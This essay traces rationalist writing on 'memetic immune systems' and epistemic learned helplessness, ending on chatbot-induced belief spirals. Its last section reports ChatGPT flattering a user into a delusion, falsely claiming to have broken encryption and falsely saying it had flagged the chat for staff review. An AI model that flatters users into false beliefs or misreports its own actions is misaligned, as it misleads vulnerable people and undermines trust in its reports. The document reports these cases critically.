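# The rationalist idea of a memetic immune system and chatbot-induced belief spirals

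## How rationalists came to think of ideas as infections, 2009 to 2012

"Memetic immune system" is a name for the habits, blind spots and social norms that stop people from acting on dangerous ideas they have encountered or even profess. The term comes from the rationalist community, the people and forums, chiefly the website LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blogs, that formed around improving human reasoning and worrying about artificial intelligence. Since 2009, its writers have argued that people need protection from persuasive arguments as well as bad ones, and that a habit of reasoning everything through can remove that protection. Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote the best-known version of this argument in his 2013 essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". From 2025, people used the same vocabulary for chatbot users who had come to hold strange beliefs after long conversations.

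"Memetic" comes from "meme", the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for an idea or practice that people copy from one another, such as a tune or a commandment. Some memes spread because they are true or useful, and others only because they are good at spreading, which is why it is tempting to compare them to viruses.

Rationalists also share a standard for how beliefs ought to change. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before considering new evidence. They then estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, with no allowance for embarrassment or other people's disapproval. Someone who gives a claim one chance in a hundred (odds of 1 to 99), and then sees evidence ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false,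 should end at 10 to 99, or about 9 percent.

### Blind spots as antibodies

Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), posted in LessWrong's first year, argued that such reasoning can be dangerous. Goetz had been reading a memoir by A. J. Jacobs, who spent a year trying to obey every rule in the Bible. Jacobs found many of the rules impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow, such as stoning adulterers or wearing tassels. Between a third and a half of Americans call the Bible the word of God, and Goetz noticed that hardly any of them are bothered by these problems.

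Goetz begins his explanation with converts, observing that people who take up a religion after the age of about 20 are generally more zealous than people who grew up in it. People raised in a religion learn which parts of it to wall off, explain away or forget, and members of a congregation come to agree, without discussing it, on what they may ignore. Converts learn the text without learning these exceptions. As a boy, Goetz heard missionaries tell stories about new converts in remote places who refused to learn from women, or who decided that the whole village must confess its sins to one another. Everyone laughed a little, but it seemed to him even then that the converts were only doing what the book said.

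Goetz generalised from this that every culture carries dangerous memes, and that a culture develops "antibodies" to a meme it has lived with for long enough. These antibodies are mostly failures of logic, in which people do not connect a belief with what follows from it, and are rarely good counter-arguments. For example, Americans declared all people equal but for generations kept slaves and denied women the vote. They also believe that hard work reliably brings success, but other blind spots keep them from all becoming Objectivists, followers of Ayn Rand's philosophy of self-interest. Goetz recalled a talk by an assistant of the Dalai Lama, who believed that life is inherently undesirable and seemed baffled when the audience asked what this would imply in other settings. Each piece of the man's knowledge had its own story and use, and he did not combine them, which Goetz took for an extreme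 form of immunity.

On this account, reason works like a drug that suppresses the immune system. A person trained to look for inconsistencies may see what a meme implies they should do, but miss the blind spot that kept it harmless. Or they may notice the blind spot and discard it without realizing that it kept them from acting on the meme. Either way, they start acting on a belief they had previously held without acting on it. Correcting one error can therefore leave a person worse off if it had been offsetting another. Goetz adapted a line from the physicist Steven Weinberg: "For a smart person to do something truly stupid, they need a theory."

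He offered three remedies, none with much confidence. The first was to be very careful when disagreeing with everyone nearby, though he added that most people are already too careful about this. The second was to listen to one's feelings, since a repulsive conclusion may be a sign of lost immunity. The third, which he thought was perhaps the most helpful, was to know that the disorder exists and that one could develop it.

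The first commenter on the essay found a gap in the argument about converts. Converting as an adult is a voluntary and radical step, so the people who do it were probably zealous beforehand. That would produce the same pattern even if immunity played no part. The missionaries' stories are harder to explain this way if whole villages converted together, but they are anecdotes remembered from childhood.

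The only figures in the essay support a side theory that radical Islam is really Westernised Islam, which arises when a student goes to Europe, picks up the Enlightenment habit of seeking logical closure, and applies it to the Koran. Goetz wrote that over half of 75 terrorists in one study had gone to a Western college and that only 9 percent had attended madrassas, Muslim religious schools. He misreported his source, Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey's *The Madrassa Myth* (2005), an opinion piece in The New York Times. It reports that 53 percent of the terrorists in the four best-documented attacks had some college education, in any country, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Nine of the 75 men, or 12 percent, had attended madrassas. A fuller version, *The Madrassa Scapegoat* (2006), covers 79 attackers and reports that 27 percent had studied in the West, with no information on the schooling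 of about a fifth.

Even 27 percent is far above the share of all Muslims who have studied in the West, so the difference needs explaining. But Bergen and Pandey cite a different explanation from the researcher Marc Sageman, that students far from home may feel alienated or oppressed and turn to militancy. They also point out that large attacks on Western targets require language and technical skills, so the sample would include many graduates whatever had radicalised them. The figure is about as probable under either of these explanations as under Goetz's, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the figure barely favours his theory over the others.

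The example of equality raises a deeper problem. The people who lost their immunity to that idea were the abolitionists and the suffragists, and the blind spots had been protecting slavery. Goetz gives no way to tell, from the inside, whether a blind spot prevents a harm or protects one. Disgust is not a reliable test, since many people found abolition repulsive too.

### The ideal of a connected mind

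Many LessWrong readers saw the loss of immunity as an achievement. One commenter under Goetz's essay pointed to the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Plenty of people say that every life counts equally and enjoy films about saving the world, but the commenter wrote that the institute's founders had tried to act on these ideas, and that almost everyone thought them very strange.

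Will Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) turned this attitude into a technique. Newsome pictured a mind as a web of beliefs, like a Bayesian network, a diagram in which changing one probability changes those linked to it. To take an idea seriously is to update one belief, accurately update the rest of the web to match, and act on the result. His best example was losing one's religion, which requires changing many other beliefs. People usually compartmentalise instead, so that their beliefs about politics, say, never affect their beliefs about science. Newsome blamed this for statisticians who play the lottery, and for AI researchers who accept that the universe has no guardian yet never conclude that their own work might be dangerous.

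He listed ideas that deserved this treatment, including existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity), molecular nanotechnology, cryonics and world economic collapse. Late in the post, he gave a warning similar to Goetz's: "Brains are fragile and some ideas are viruses". He thought some ideas were better left alone for the sake of one's mental health.

A commenter, rwallace, answered that minds have compartments for the same reason warships do, to limit the spread of damage. His example was a professional biochemist who had written a careful book against evolution, full of arguments that rwallace, a layman, thought he could knock down in five minutes. Had the man kept his faith apart from his work, he would have avoided the blunder. Being an atheist would have saved him too, but that is no general solution, because everyone holds at least one bad idea that would do damage if they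 took it seriously. (For rwallace the Singularity, the prospect of runaway machine intelligence, was one.)

One reader replied that a ship's compartments are a bad design if small holes are common and the crew never mends a hole that floods only one compartment. Another doubted that the mind's compartments are a safety device. Evolution assembled the mind piecemeal, so beliefs may be separate because nothing has connected them. If that is right, Goetz's antibodies are partly an illusion. Some blind spots would protect people by luck, and nobody could infer from a blind spot's existence that it protects against anything.

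Complete propagation does more harm the more often the first update is wrong. In a well-connected web, a mistaken belief reaches every other belief, including those a person would need to catch the mistake. Newsome himself gave up the position. The post now opens with a note that its author no longer endorses it, and he returned to it in a 2012 post titled "Posts I repent of".

### Ideas that harm the people who hear them

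Goetz and Newsome both worried about what people do with ideas, whereas a memetic hazard is an idea thought to directly harm the people who learn it, or to spread through them at their expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had been working on a related concept, the information hazard, since at least 2009, the date of a draft of his paper *Information Hazards* (2011). The published version defines it as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Most of the types he describes involve conventional dangers, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, but a few are closer to Goetz's concerns.

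One of Bostrom's categories is the "ideological hazard", in which true information harms someone only because of what he already believes. In his example, Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and means to obey it, but doesn't know that it commands its readers to drink sea water. If someone tells him, he obeys and becomes ill. Goetz's convert, reading the Bible for the first time, is in a similar position. Bostrom also described a "de-biasing hazard", the harm that comes from losing a useful bias, and remarked in passing that "the gullible often have reason to avoid the highly persuasive". He warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and that an excessive fear of contamination is "stultifying" and can end in bigotry.

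LessWrong had its own test case in July 2010, when a user called Roko posted the argument now known as Roko's basilisk. The wiki page *Roko's basilisk* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, starts its explanation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so standard decision theory recommends it. But if the players are exact copies of each other, both will make the same choice. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating pays more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had proposed a decision theory that takes such correlations into account, even between agents who never meet or who live at different times.

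Roko saw that if agents can cooperate across time in this way, they can perhaps make threats across time too. A benevolent future AI would want to exist as early as possible, so it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks and did not give all their spare income to reducing them. The threat could work only on someone who had imagined the AI and foreseen what it would do, so hearing the argument supposedly put a person in danger. Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. The name "basilisk" comes from a 1988 science fiction story by David Langford about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it.

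Other users quickly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone for past choices would use up resources and change nothing. Under Yudkowsky's theory, an agent might still carry out the punishment, but only if each side knew the other's reasoning in enormous detail. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knows enough to get into that position, even deliberately. The AI would also do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out, and a person who firmly ignores all blackmail gives a blackmailer no reason to threaten them.

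Yudkowsky nonetheless deleted the post with an angry comment and banned the subject for several years. He wrote in the comment that the argument might cause nightmares (Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity Institute already had terrible ones) and that thinking about such blackmailers in detail might give them a motive. He later wrote on Reddit that he had always thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but had feared that somebody might repair it and had seen no benefit to anyone in reading it. He also called his outburst foolish. His 2010 comment sounds much more alarmed than this later account.

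The ban backfired. RationalWiki, an outside site, took it as proof that LessWrong users believed the argument. Because those users could not discuss it on LessWrong, RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for years. By 2014 the basilisk had reached the webcomic xkcd and the magazine Slate, which called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post written after these articles, complains that critics described the argument as a way of extracting donations without ever citing anyone who had used it that way. One reader there reasonably cautioned against the usual lesson that censorship backfires, since nobody hears of censorship that works and famous failures therefore cannot show how often it fails.

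The only evidence that the basilisk harmed people who heard it is the one report of nightmares, and Yudkowsky later wrote that as far as he knew nobody had "actually been bitten by it". The idea undoubtedly spread easily, but almost nobody accepted its reasoning, and people passed it on mainly because someone had called it dangerous.

### Contagion and company

In later years the community had worse harm to explain than nightmares. Several people in and around its organisations had broken down, and some small groups had drifted into extreme beliefs or conduct. When members talked of contagion, they could now mean either of two easily confused claims. One is that certain ideas damage the people who think about them. The other is that people take on strange beliefs from those around them when they are under pressure and have nobody outside the group to consult.

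Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes what she calls a psychotic break in October 2017, after which she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and attended events around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills. During the break, she believed that she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for days she did not move for fear of hurting the people near her. She connects the content of these beliefs to her work. Colleagues had discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when advanced AI might arrive, because they thought open discussion could bring it sooner and make it more dangerous. She suggests it is unsurprising that, after more than a year of considering that a blog post might end the world, she came to think her own mental movements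 could. In a sequel, *Occupational Infohazards*, she adds that her job required her to think seriously about scenarios in which an AI tortures vast numbers of people.

Taylor mostly describes her circumstances, though her account sounds like one of harm caused by an idea. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. She was afraid to criticise the institution, had lost days of sleep, and had taken psychedelic drugs. Some people in her circle feared that one person could implant "mental subprocesses", or demons, in another, an almost literal form of contagion. More modestly, Taylor suggests that people absorb habits and ways of thinking from each other without noticing. She thinks someone can safely explore even very odd ideas with friends who will talk them through and check them against reality. Around MIRI and CFAR, she writes, people discussed the idea of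 implanted subprocesses covertly and told those who believed it that they were crazy. Some former colleagues replied that their own years there had been very different.

In the sequel she also sharply criticizes the hazard label. She argues that calling information hazardous kept people from looking into how others were harmed, and that MIRI's secrecy hid the facts people needed to judge whether it was sensible.

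The ideas do not seem to cause breakdowns on their own. Slate described the basilisk to its readers, and no wave of breakdowns is known to have followed. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that some research groups in the community stayed basically normal to the end while others spiralled into abuse. It also describes a selection effect, similar to the first objection to Goetz. The promise of LessWrong's founding texts appeals most to people with serious problems to solve, and most members of the troubled groups were already in a precarious state, for instance through mental illness or lack of money. The ideas may still have contributed, since the content of Taylor's fears came from somewhere. But she reports at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the immediate circle without saying how many people were in it, so her report cannot show that the rate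 was unusual.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, proposed a wholly social explanation in *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (2023). ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of an overlapping movement that tries to do the most good with its resources.) He assumes that people badly want to fit in. In his account, a group forms around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or helping as many people as possible, and respects members who visibly meet it. Insecure members compete to display their devotion. Moderates leave, which raises the standard for those who remain, and the displays grow more extreme. Members need not find the standard sensible, because each is guessing what the others expect. Habryka thinks that around 90 percent of people could end up with extreme beliefs in the wrong company, and that the same wish to fit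 in keeps most people ordinary. He gave the hypothesis no more than even odds of explaining the cases he had in mind.

In this account, the content of an idea matters mainly because it affects where the competition leads. Monks who try to outdo one another may only meditate all day, while people who want to change the world can do a lot more damage. Habryka's remedies were also social. He advised people to belong to more than one group, to stay out of positions of insecurity, and to be wary of secrecy, because it stops outsiders from checking their judgment. He kept Goetz's word "antibodies" for the protection that isolated groups lack and might have shared with longer-lived communities. But he was glad that rationalists did without many of these antibodies, since the norms that keep a group stable often get in the way of thinking hard.

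## "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" and the charge of closed-mindedness

Scott Alexander wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) after a friend in business complained that he could not find anyone to hire with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient, and he thought that much of CFAR's purpose was to find or create people who would do so. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that it would be "the worst idea ever".

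In psychology, learned helplessness is the state of an animal or person who has failed so often to escape something unpleasant that they no longer try. In Alexander's version, a person who knows they cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in some field stops letting arguments in that field persuade them.

Alexander himself feels helpless to judge arguments about ancient history. When he was young he read pseudohistory, and the best of it was *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously right that Alexander could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did, they seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

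Alexander escaped mainly by reading other cranks. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have proved their case, but they could not all be right. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and the giant waves from a meteor strike all at once. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he chose to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now brings him a good argument that historians have the Early Bronze Age all wrong, he will say that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind.

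### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian action. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and he should stick with his prior.

Suppose he gives a theory about the Bronze Age a 1 percent chance of being right (odds of 1 to 99), and then reads a book that convinces him of it. His being convinced is evidence for the theory only if such a book would convince him more often when the theory is true than when it is false. If it would convince him 90 percent of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1 percent. If it would convince him 90 percent of the time when the theory is true and only 30 percent when it is false, the ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 99, and the probability rises to about 2.9 percent.

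The rival cranks gave Alexander a rough idea of the figure he needed. At most one of four incompatible theories of the Flood can be true, so if all four convinced him, at least three false ones did. If false theories convince a reader nine times out of ten, his ratio is at most 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, even if true theories convince him every time. Being convinced should therefore raise his 1 percent to no more than about 1.1 percent. Alexander's sample was small and included some very gifted cranks, but it was evidence about his own judgment in one field.

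The calculation does not support his vow never to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, though. With a prior of 1 percent, he still gives them one chance in a hundred. Denying even the slightest possibility means a prior of zero, and since zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, no discovery could change his mind. He may have meant the vow only as a way to end a conversation, but he kept it when he reposted the essay with slight edits in 2019 as *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

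Ignoring arguments is also a mistake for anyone whose ratio is well above 1. Five independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 243 and raise a theory's probability from 1 percent to about 71 percent. But the arguments in a single book are rarely independent, because one author chose them all and could leave out anything that weakened them.

Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer in the community, pointed out in a comment on the original essay that the Bayesian claim needs extra assumptions. If half of someone's beliefs are false but 90 percent of the arguments they hear are right, they would do better to believe everything they hear, even if the false arguments are exactly as convincing as the true ones. Another commenter doubted that someone surrounded by such reliable arguments would end up with so many false beliefs. Gwern's point still holds, because the evidence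 includes an argument's source as well as how convincing it sounds, and Alexander was dealing with a genre that is nearly always wrong.

### Engineers, doctors and everyone else

Alexander says he trusts his own reason in most matters and stops trusting it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He recommends much more epistemic helplessness for most other people. He thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on almost any topic, and that any politician, crooked businessman or smooth-talking lover could do the same. In his view, uneducated people are right to protect themselves by refusing every belief that sounds weird.

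Newsome had presented taking ideas seriously as a skill worth practising. Alexander thought it a terrible idea for 99 percent of people 99 percent of the time, or at least the last skill anyone should learn. The people he knew who were best at it were also the smartest, but he suspected that only their intelligence had kept the habit from being disastrous. Even they made exceptions for arguments such as Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Alexander had never heard a coherent answer to this argument, but he had never met anyone who acted on it either.

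Alexander's example of people with too little helplessness is terrorists. He had heard of a study which found that they were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. He suggested that a sufficiently clever engineer has never lost out by believing a bad argument, and so has no reason to distrust a good-sounding case for terrorism, while other people would reply that you can prove anything with arguments. This resembles Goetz's theory about Muslim students in the West and has the same weakness, which is that other explanations fit the figures about as well. Alexander mentions one, that engineering encourages black-and-white thinking. The essay gives no evidence that any of these men became terrorists because an argument persuaded them.

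Responsible doctors are at the other extreme. Alexander once heard someone complain both that doctors ignore the most exciting new studies and that 50 to 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors ignore new studies because so many are wrong. Theories that trace every illness to some obscure chemical can sound convincing even to him, a psychiatrist. So he sees the appeal of a profession that waits for repeated trials and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and has institutes to review the evidence. It would be wrong to call such a doctor closed-minded, since she relies on a process whose conclusions can and do change.

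This works only as long as the process deserves trust, and a person who defers to experts still has to judge which ones deserve it. A passage in the 2013 essay, cut from the 2019 version, describes how the book *Good Calories, Bad Calories* frightened Alexander by making a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong. He had no good way to decide whether to dismiss the book as another Velikovsky or stop trusting the establishment. If he stopped, he did not know how much else he would have to reconsider, and he wondered whether he would have to read the papers in favour of homeopathy with an open mind.

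Alexander concedes at the end that he is glad some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness. They are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and publicize the possibility enough for others to consider it. Helplessness may therefore be good for most individuals but disastrous if everyone adopts it. He does not explain how a person could tell whether they should adopt it.

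### Whether to keep looking

Several readers of the original essay thought Scott Alexander had given up too early. One commenter, celandine13, used to believe whatever she had read last, as he did, but found that weird claims are usually not that hard to check. When one interests her, she looks at Wikipedia and reads one scholarly paper, and if she is still unsure, she reads several more and asks experts. She is not a biologist, but she can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and whether a claim needs five separate hypotheses to be true at once. Another commenter knew people with science PhDs who sounded as confident as she did and thought global warming was a hoax.

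When someone made a similar suggestion, that people should test ideas against reality, Alexander replied that this is exactly the problem. People can usually choose which of several conflicting studies to believe, and the questions that are trivial to test are the least vulnerable to cranks. Checks like celandine13's work best on careless mistakes, such as the arithmetic errors she had found in a popular fitness author's books. But they can be worthwhile without being perfect. If a reader still recognises 90 percent of true theories but cuts the share of false ones that convince him from 90 percent to 30, his likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 3.

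Chris Hallquist recommended suspending judgment. He wrote that believing one person's argument without looking further means trusting that person to have the facts right and to have left out nothing relevant. In the creationism debates he had followed, it eventually became clear who was right, and he found it easy not to decide until then. Alexander replied that evolution is a special case. He starts out so confident in evolution that clever creationists never tempt him, and experts rebut creationists point by point. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistory, and he had never found a mainstream nutritionist who really addressed the arguments of paleo diet advocates.

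The two men disagree less than they seem to. Suspending judgment can mean leaving one's opinion where it was until more evidence arrives, which is the right response by Alexander's calculation. If it instead means giving Velikovsky even odds, one book has moved the reader from 1 percent to 50 percent.

Another commenter, komponisto, objected that ordinary people already lean too far towards helplessness, and that nobody should celebrate or teach it. He said he would accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander answered that this needed more support, and that weakening people's defences would produce many new terrorists and homeopaths for each better-than-average thinker, though neither offered figures.

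In the same thread komponisto recommended an older alternative, Anna Salamon's *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010). Salamon used the name "Ostrich Theory" for the view that people are more likely to act sensibly if they don't think further, and cited Goetz's essay as an example. She agreed that explicit reasoning often goes badly wrong. She thought the beliefs of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, were no crazier than most people's, but that he was unusual in acting on them. Still, she compared reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. Once you know his limitations, you can listen to him safely and don't need to gag him. She advised people to study the track records of different ways of judging and, when arguments conflict, to notice that they are confused and look for more information rather than give up or take a vote.

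Salamon also warned against beliefs that swing with whatever one has just read, as Alexander's did over Velikovsky. A good reasoner should not be able to predict which way their beliefs will move. In the earlier example with a ratio of 3, a convincing book raises the theory's probability from 1 percent to 2.9 percent. A book that fails to convince should lower it to about 0.14 percent, because only 10 percent of true theories fail to convince this reader, compared with 70 percent of false ones. He can expect to find the book convincing about 31 percent of the time, and the weighted average of the two results is exactly the original 1 percent. If he expects any such book to convince him, he should give very little weight to being convinced.

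Alexander's own story partly supports Salamon. More rebuttals did not help him, but learning about the other cranks, a different kind of information, did. Still, knowing one's weaknesses may help less than she hoped. In a footnote, she acknowledges that a colleague mentioned studies finding that people cannot discount a source they know to be unreliable. A commenter under her post, who had reasoned their way into joining a multi-level marketing company and lost a year and most of their friends, wrote that being able to list one's biases "doesn't grant you immunity".

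Ten years after his essay, Alexander made his own case for looking into fringe claims in *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* (2023). Chris Kavanagh, an academic and podcaster, had mocked him for writing 25,000 words on ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug that some people promoted as a treatment for Covid-19. Alexander recalled that as a teenager he had believed Graham Hancock's theory of a lost civilisation like Atlantis, and had even learned to scuba dive and seen the supposed underwater pyramids. The sceptics he read called believers stupid or racist, but none explained the pyramids. He blames those sceptics for what he calls a five-year wild-goose chase, which ended after he learned enough geology to understand how natural processes can make rocks look artificial.

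He also argued that people cannot always rely on experts. About thirty studies had supported ivermectin before better explanations emerged, and on many questions each side cites its own studies. Since everyone must form their own opinion at some point, he thinks they should practise on questions where nearly all experts agree. If they reach a different answer from the experts, they can look for their mistake.

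This is hard to reconcile with Alexander not wanting to hear arguments about the Bronze Age, unless practising on an argument is separate from believing it. Alexander treats the expert consensus as an answer key, so a person can work through a fringe argument without letting the result decide what they believe. Enough practice would also give them a record of how often false arguments fool them, which the Bayesian argument requires. But nobody has time to write 25,000 words about every crank theory.

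### Outside ancient history

A LessWrong commenter argued in 2021 that epistemic learned helplessness tends to spread beyond the fields where it is appropriate. Nobody can master every subject, so people are right to distrust their own judgment in some of them, but they may come to distrust it about anything that seems hard. The commenter worried about researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such researchers cannot follow an idea very far if they keep stopping to ask whether some clever person would disagree. The other person in the discussion replied that they explored exotic hypotheticals all the time without this trouble. That is a fair answer as far as research goes, since a person can work out what follows from an idea without believing it.

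But Alexander generalized from evidence that he was gullible in one field. He recommended that the average person reject anything weird in every field, without estimating how often weird arguments mislead people. He himself noted that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird.

Moral questions are especially difficult. A public that refused every strange moral argument would have kept slavery. A law student who read the 2019 repost gave an opposing example from their research on the history of eugenics. The student reported that virtually everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a Catholic whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, and the student could not say whether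 his religion, temperament or luck had led him to the right answer.

Alexander also treats resisting clever arguments and deferring to experts as one policy, but in *Buck v. Bell* they could have led to different votes. A judge who resisted clever arguments might have voted with Butler, while one who deferred to the experts of the day would have voted for sterilisation, because those experts were making the dangerous argument. In ancient history the two policies usually lead to the same conclusion, because the cranks are outside the profession.

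### Closed-mindedness based on knowledge

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness on different grounds in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that being open-minded towards an argument requires being willing to lose confidence in one's view if, after spending time on the argument, one finds every step compelling and cannot find a flaw. He thinks people should often be unwilling to do this. Someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy also knows that any argument to the contrary is misleading, and should not let it reduce their confidence. Most people already respond this way to Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves. They still believe in motion even though they cannot say what is wrong with the arguments. Fantl applies the same reasoning to some controversial questions, including vaccines and global warming.

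Alexander argues from his inability to judge, whereas Fantl argues from knowledge. Their arguments share a step, though there is no reason to think either took it from the other. Fantl says that amateurs should not be surprised when a sophisticated argument looks flawless to them, since they would probably miss any flaw. Failing to find a flaw is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is sound, with a Bayesian likelihood ratio close to 1.

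Critics find it odd that a novice can apparently keep knowledge that an expert may lose. When neither can find a flaw in a new argument against something they both know, the expert has more reason to be surprised and may no longer know it. Fantl grants that a novice who learns of the expert's failure may lose the knowledge too. The critics argue that novices can usually dismiss such arguments because they have reason to believe that experts reject them, which is close to Alexander's reason for trusting archaeologists.

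People who only think they know something can also abuse Fantl's principle. He replies that people can misapply any true rule. A dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, and this is true even if a cook is sometimes wrong about the ingredients. But he accepts that he says little in his book about how to tell when one has knowledge, and in most real disputes both sides think they do. Alexander's test is easier to apply, because people can at least partly check how often false arguments have fooled them.

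Miriam Schleifer McCormick, in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), agrees that people rarely have to be open-minded about claims they know are false. She disputes Fantl's view that people often should not argue with those who believe such claims. Fantl thinks that a person whose mind is made up must either admit it, which puts the believer off, or hide it, which is deceptive. McCormick imagines a good friend who loses their job, spends months at home on social media, and starts to repeat ideas from the QAnon conspiracy theory. One can listen to the friend and try to understand what drew them in without treating the theory as possibly true. She argues that withholding some opinions is not always deceptive, and that the friend could even share the goal of regaining their autonomy.

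Fantl replied that such a friend wants to share an amazing discovery and discuss the evidence point by point, and would be less willing to talk if they knew the other person had no interest in learning from them. He accepted that some people are charismatic enough to admit they have no such interest and still change a friend's mind, but said he had never managed it himself.

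## How chatbot delusions were explained and counted from 2025

In 2025, newspapers began to report on people who had become convinced of strange ideas that they had worked out with a chatbot, one reply at a time, whereas Alexander had been convinced by Velikovsky's finished book. In such a belief spiral, a person grows more confident in a false belief as a chatbot repeatedly reinforces it. The popular label, "AI psychosis", also covers psychotic episodes linked to chatbot use. It is not a clinical diagnosis, and some people given the label have odd beliefs but no other sign of mental illness.

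### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, gave his entire ChatGPT history to The New York Times. In their article about it, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman trace his delusion to a question he asked about pi in May 2025, after his son showed him a video. The conversation turned to physics, and Brooks remarked that current models of the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought the chatbot's tone changed here from accurate to flattering.

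By midnight, Brooks was asking whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". Over three weeks and some 300 hours, he asked for more than 50 such reality checks, and it reassured him every time. It also falsely claimed to have used their new mathematics to break the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks, who had not finished high school, lacked the training to tell that this was untrue. He believed the world's computer security was in danger and wrote to the US National Security Agency and others. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious.

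Brooks kept asking whether he was wrong, as a careful person should, but he was asking ChatGPT, which would have reassured him whether his theory was true or false. Each answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so even fifty of them gave him almost no evidence either way. He stopped believing the theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". However, when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the conversation to continue, both replied much as ChatGPT had. Brooks, by contrast, had told Gemini the whole story at once, without the exchanges that had built it up.

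Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the full transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks, after the illusion broke, that it had flagged the conversation for OpenAI's staff to review. ChatGPT could not do this, but Adler found the claim so convincing that he checked with the company. OpenAI responded to his findings by saying that the chats were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

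Professionals disagreed about what had happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Most cases are documented in much less detail. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warned that media reports may leave out relevant facts, such as a family history of schizophrenia. The expert also warned that people in these cases often stay up all night and cut themselves off from others, which is bad for anyone's mental health.

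### Flattery as a cause

John David Pressman, who writes about the psychology of language models, tried to sort out the causes of chatbot delusions in a LessWrong post in July 2025. The venture capitalist Geoff Lewis had just published bizarre ChatGPT screenshots that seemed to fascinate him. Pressman immediately recognized them as imitations of the SCP Foundation, a website of horror fiction written as secret case files, and lost interest. He wondered why Lewis hadn't had the same "automatic immune reaction", which in Pressman's case evidently came from knowing the genre.

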